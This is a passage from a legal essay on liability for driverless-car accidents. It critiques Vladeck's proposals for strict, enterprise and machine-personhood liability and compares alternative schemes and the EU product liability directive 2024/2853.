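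Hubbard accepts that some people in this position will go uncompensated even when the car was defective. But he rejects the argument, which he attributes to Jeffrey Gurney, that product liability is therefore too "cost-prohibitive" for driverless cars. He replies that litigation costs have always deterred some claims, and that critics must show that the new technology makes those costs unacceptable. That is true, but it does not solve the problem for the cyclist, who would be worse off than if a person had been driving.

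Some claimants may avoid much of this expense by suing over how the car drove. In *Nilsson v. General Motors* (2018), the motorcyclist Oscar Nilsson sued GM after a collision in San Francisco with a self-driving Chevrolet Bolt that GM's subsidiary Cruise was testing. He alleged that the car had begun to change lanes and then veered back into his path. He claimed that the car had driven negligently and did not plead a product defect. Jurors can usually judge a person's driving without expert witnesses, as Hubbard notes, and they could probably judge a computer's lane change in much the same way. Huberman's proposal to make companies answer for their machines' bad driving would give such claims a stronger legal basis.

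GM settled with Nilsson in 2018, so the court never ruled on whether a company is liable for its car's careless driving when none of its employees was careless. Even if the company is liable, the claim helps only people whom a reasonable human driver would have hurt less or not at all. On Waymo's figures, it would not help the child in Santa Monica unless a jury decided that a reasonable driver would have approached the school more slowly.

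## Accidents that no defect explains, and who should pay

Vladeck uses a third accident involving Mrs. Arnold to show where existing law fails. She again darts in front of a driverless car, which its designers have programmed to avoid hitting people above all else. The car could turn sharply, which would probably spare her but send it into a brick wall. It could also brake hard, but it might still hit her, and the car close behind might run into it. The designers wanted it to brake and steer into the wall, because they judged the car strong enough to protect its passengers from unreasonable risk. Instead, it brakes gently. It misses the wall and avoids a collision with the car behind, but it injures Mrs. Arnold.

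Vladeck presents this as a milder version of the HAL problem. He has in mind rare failures that cannot be traced to any defect and are inexplicable, by which he means that the car's actions are incompatible with its "decision-making design".

He thinks every defect claim would probably fail. He rules out a manufacturing defect because the car's mechanical features worked perfectly. The consumer expectations test is unlikely to help, since the accident is so unusual that jurors would have no reasoned view of how the car should have behaved. Under the risk-utility test, Mrs. Arnold would again need costly expert evidence of a better design. She could not propose a human driver as the better design, because human drivers crash so often. Jurors might also decide that the car had acted sensibly.

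### The manufacturing claim

Vladeck's reason for excluding a manufacturing defect does not match his definition of one. He earlier defines it as a failure to conform to the manufacturer's own specifications or requirements, and the definition is not limited to mechanical parts. The manufacturer required this car to avoid people whatever the consequences, and the car failed to. He also describes an inexplicable accident as one in which the car acts incompatibly with its design, which is very close to how he describes a manufacturing defect.

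The manufacturer could reasonably reply that every car of this model may run the same software, whereas a bicycle with a cracked fork differs from the others that left the factory. If the cars would all have braked gently in the same position, this one matches the product the manufacturer designed, and the flaw is in the design. A court would have to decide whether the "intended design" means the software the engineers approved or the behaviour they hoped to get from it. If it means the behaviour, almost any programming error becomes a manufacturing defect, and courts would probably resist that result. The claim would be stronger if this car's copy of the software was corrupted. If the car had learned to brake gently after it was sold, Mrs. Arnold would face another obstacle, because the defect normally has to exist at the time of sale.

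Vladeck may be right that the manufacturing claim fails, but the manufacturer's reply makes the design claim stronger than he allows. Mrs. Arnold needs a reasonable alternative design, and the designers had already decided that the car should hit the wall and that its passengers would be safe enough. That decision is good evidence that the risk to the passengers was worth taking. She would still need an engineer to show that the software could have followed the instruction reliably. In California, once she proved that the design caused her injury, the manufacturer would have to justify the design. Vladeck may also be too pessimistic about consumer expectations. A juror doesn't need to understand the software to expect a car to brake hard when someone is right in front of it.

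Vladeck makes her case look weaker by calling the car's choice "objectively reasonable" and crediting it with "swift and decisive action" to minimise the harm to her. On his facts, the car braked gently when a sharp turn would probably have avoided her altogether. He gives no speeds, but suppose the car was doing 20 mph and had 12 feet in which to brake, as in his earlier scenario. It would hit her at about 17 mph if it braked gently, at 0.3 g, and at about 9 mph if it braked at 0.9 g. The harder impact carries more than three times the energy. The danger from the car behind might justify some of the difference, but Vladeck doesn't weigh it. A jury could find the design defective if the choice was unreasonable, and if it was reasonable, it is unclear why anyone should have to pay for it.

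### Failures that happen only once

Mrs. Arnold could also ask the jury to infer a defect under *res ipsa loquitur*. Vladeck doubts this would work, because the Restatement's rule covers only failures that "ordinarily" result from a defect. Unlike the Toyota claimants, the victim of a one-off failure has no pattern of failures to show. The rule also excludes accidents caused solely by something other than a defect.

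But "ordinarily" refers to what usually causes that kind of accident, not how often it happens. Steering wheels rarely come off new cars, but a jury may still infer a defect when one does. Vladeck himself cites *Nelson v. American Airlines* (1968), in which a passenger was hurt when an airliner suddenly descended, possibly because of an autopilot fault. A California appeal court inferred negligence from that one event. The airline could rebut the inference by showing that the autopilot was not to blame or that the cause could not have been prevented. Mrs. Arnold would have a harder time getting the inference than an airline passenger would, mainly because the manufacturer could blame her for dashing into the road.

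The remaining accidents show no pattern and no evidence of a malfunction, and they may have another plausible cause. Vladeck concedes that they may prove to be "the null set", yet his conclusion refers to what will happen "when the inevitable occurs". Autonomous machines will almost inevitably injure people, but he does not show that any of those injuries will be impossible to trace.

Near the end of the essay, he also widens the class to include harm where it is "impossible or impracticable" to assign fault to a specific person. Proof may be impracticable for the injured cyclist who cannot afford experts, even though somebody may well be at fault. A rule that covered such cases would replace a large part of product liability.

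### Strict liability without a defect

Vladeck wants courts to create a form of strict liability, "completely uncoupled from notions of fault", for accidents that no one can explain. Courts usually make a blasting company pay without fault because blasting is unusually dangerous. Vladeck does not rely on that reason, since driverless cars should be less dangerous than the cars they replace. He calls his rule court-compelled insurance. Unlike the no-fault car insurance that some states adopted in the 1970s and 1980s, it would let victims keep their access to the courts.

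Vladeck gives four reasons for holding the car's creators strictly liable. It is unfair to leave a loss with someone who was injured through no fault of their own. The creators can absorb the cost or spread it through their prices. Strict liability would save the expense of litigating a fault that nobody can find. Because it is predictable, it may also encourage innovation more than a search for blame would.

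The fairness argument is the strongest, but it fits Mrs. Arnold badly because she ran into the road without looking. Vladeck calls her a "daredevil" but doesn't say whether her carelessness would reduce her award. A passenger whose car swerved into a wall on an empty road would have been a better example.

The other three reasons apply to far more than inexplicable accidents. A manufacturer can spread the cost of a provable defect just as easily, and a rule for a handful of cases will have little effect on innovation. Limiting the rule to inexplicable accidents would also reduce the savings, because the parties would first have to litigate whether the accident was inexplicable. The claimant would argue that the car was defective or, failing that, that the accident could not be explained. The manufacturer would look for an explanation that cleared the car, and both sides would hire much the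 same experts as before.

Vladeck also describes the rule in two incompatible ways. In his introduction, he would infer a defect from the accident, even against "compelling evidence" that there was none, and he treats this as a restatement of *res ipsa loquitur*. Later he no longer requires a defect. An ordinary inference helps a claimant who lacks direct proof, but the manufacturer can rebut it with evidence. If no evidence can rebut it, the inference is in effect a rule that the manufacturer must pay. Vladeck is more candid in the later version, which also lets a court avoid declaring a car defective when the evidence suggests otherwise.

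### Sharing the cost

Existing law would probably make the car's manufacturer pay and leave it to recover money from its suppliers. Vladeck thinks the right to recover may be worthless after an unexplained accident, because the manufacturer cannot show that a supplier's part caused it. Yet the sensors and computers that suppliers make may be the parts most prone to undetectable failure. He also worries that suppliers who never share the cost will have less reason to improve their products.

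Vladeck proposes common enterprise liability. The Federal Trade Commission, where he had worked, uses this doctrine to hold related companies jointly liable for fraud. Courts look for signs such as common control, shared offices and mixed funds. Vladeck would hold companies liable without fault, requiring only that they had worked towards the common end of producing the car. He admits that this departs substantially from the doctrine, which is meant to stop fraudsters from hiding behind a group of companies. An independent maker of laser sensors is not doing that. He compares his scheme to the federal programme for children injured by vaccines, which pays claims from a tax on vaccine sales. But Congress created that programme, and a court would struggle to work out how much each supplier should contribute.

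Vladeck's other solution is to make the car a legal person, so that it becomes a principal in its own right and the victim can sue it. State law would require the car to have its own insurance, funded by a pool that might include the manufacturer, suppliers and buyer. A "kill switch" could disable the car if the insurance lapsed. Vladeck credits the idea of legal personhood for machines to his colleague Lawrence Solum, who raised it in 1992, and compares it to the legal status of corporations.

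Nearly all the benefit of this proposal comes from the insurance. A legislature could require the same policy, with the same kill switch, and let victims claim directly from the insurer without making the car a person. Personhood would not settle when the car is liable, and a car with no assets beyond itself and its policy could not pay a judgment that exceeded their value. Vladeck notes that the law already allows some actions against objects, so even suing the car may not require personhood.

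### Funds, averages and private insurance

The tort scholars Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin would apply strict responsibility to almost every injury caused by a highly automated car. They describe their scheme, Manufacturer Enterprise Responsibility, in Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2018). Manufacturers would pay into a national fund, at first based on their market share and later on the claims their cars generated. The fund would compensate passengers and bystanders for bodily injury "arising out of the operation" of a car at SAE level 4 or 5, whether or not the car was defective. It would cover all medical expenses, up to $1 million in lost wages and up to $500,000 for specified lasting injuries. In return, victims would lose the right to sue over a defect.

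Abraham and Rabin expect juries to find it increasingly hard to identify a reasonable alternative design as cars come to share similar software that keeps learning. Their fund would avoid that inquiry and simplify the brick-wall problem. The manufacturer would pay whether the car injured its passengers or a pedestrian, so it would have a reason to program the less harmful choice. Suppliers would stay outside the scheme, and the manufacturer could recover from them by contract, which seems more workable than asking a court to divide the damages. Mrs. Arnold might still get nothing, because the fund could exclude a pedestrian who was very largely responsible for the accident.

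The scheme would begin when highly automated vehicles made up 25 percent of those registered in the United States, and today's robotaxi fleets are far below that level. Ryan Calo's response, *Commuting to Mars* (2019), calls the plan sensible for the way people use cars now but objects that it assumes private ownership. If companies run their own fleets, the manufacturer and the owner may be the same. Robotaxis have partly borne this out, although a fund could charge a fleet operator as easily as a manufacturer. Calo also objects that a single federal scheme would stop states from experimenting, and he asks why cars should have such a regime when drones and surgical robots raise the same problem of obscure software. Abraham's later work with Sharkey, *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), proposes diverse approaches to AI liability and considers what insurance would be available.

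Even if liability doesn't require a defect, the parties can still dispute what caused a crash. Ellen Bublick reviewed the proposal in 2018 for Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, and pointed out that weather and road design will still contribute to crashes. Someone must decide whether a skid on black ice arose from the car's operation or from the ice. The same question would arise under Vladeck's rule.

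In *Reasonable AI*, Mihailis Diamantis (2025) proposes keeping negligence but judging the software by its overall record. An algorithm would be negligent if it caused injury more often than the combined rate for all humans and AI systems engaged in the same activity. Suppose human drivers injure four people per million miles and automated cars injure one. The combined rate is 3.7 if humans drive 90 percent of the miles, but falls to 1.3 if automated cars do. A car that injured two people per million miles would therefore pass while humans did most of the driving and fail once automated cars did.

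This standard works even when there are few similar algorithms to compare, and it encourages companies to release software that makes the roads safer. Diamantis considers strict liability too rigid and fears that it would discourage innovation, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*. His test doesn't require anyone to explain the software's decision, so it solves Vladeck's tracing problem. But Mrs. Arnold's claim would then depend mainly on how the software performed over millions of other miles. If that record was good, she would lose no matter how strangely the car had behaved in front of her.

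In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), Gregory Dickinson doubts that any new scheme is needed. He cites Vladeck for the view that established product liability suits autonomous machines, and argues that courts can adapt general rules better than legislators can write special ones. For accidents with no identifiable fault, he lists several options, including Vladeck's strict liability, *res ipsa loquitur* and Diamantis's standard. Another is to change nothing, since the law compensates only people whom someone has wronged. He considers private insurance a more efficient way to cover the remaining losses.

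The two are closer than this suggests, because Vladeck also wants judges to make the new rule. They differ over who should bear a loss that is nobody's fault. Private insurance can pay a pedestrian's hospital bill quickly and without a lawsuit, but the pedestrian has to buy it, and those without it get nothing. It also gives the manufacturer no reason to prevent the next accident. That may be tolerable if these accidents are as rare as Vladeck expects, but it would be much less so if they included every accident whose cause is merely too expensive to prove.

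*Applying a Common Enterprise Theory of Liability to Clinical AI Systems* (Chan, 2022) proposes treating doctors, hospitals and the makers of diagnostic AI as a single enterprise. A patient harmed by a wrong diagnosis could then recover without first working out which of them was responsible. Chan argues that strict liability would also give all of them a strong incentive to take care. The proposal is much broader than Vladeck's, because it also covers accidents in which someone was at fault. It would also make parties with quite different duties share liability, and a careful doctor might reasonably object to sharing the cost of a programmer's mistake.

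### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) still requires a defect but makes that requirement easier to meet. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after that date, so older cars stay under the 1985 rules.

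The directive defines software, including AI systems that run in the cloud, as a product. Vladeck notes that American courts have usually treated computer code as a service, although that was changing when he wrote. The directive also counts a company that builds a product for its own use as a manufacturer, which should include a robotaxi company that makes its own cars.

A product is defective under Article 7 if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take into account any ability the product has to keep learning after it is sold. The recitals, which explain the directive but are not binding, go further. Under recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". Under recital 50, manufacturers should also remain liable for defects that arise after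 sale through machine-learning software within their control. A manufacturer's argument that the car was sound when it was sold would be much weaker in Europe than in the United States.

Claimants also get help with proof. Once a claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer doesn't comply. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect is likely for the court to presume one. Under Recital 48, someone suing over an AI system can show this difficulty without explaining how the system works. The manufacturer can still contest the presumption.

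These rules would help Mrs. Arnold if the accident happened in Europe with a car new enough to be covered. She could obtain the car's records and the designers' instruction about the wall, and argue that the public is entitled to expect a car to brake hard for a pedestrian. The directive would give the manufacturer a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while the manufacturer controlled the car, although member states may remove this defence for certain products. Her own negligence could reduce or eliminate her award.

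The European Union has therefore done most to help people whose cars probably had a defect they cannot prove. If Mrs. Arnold's car had no defect, the directive would give her no claim. But recital 32 would make it hard for a manufacturer to argue that software that unexpectedly injured someone was as safe as the public was entitled to expect.
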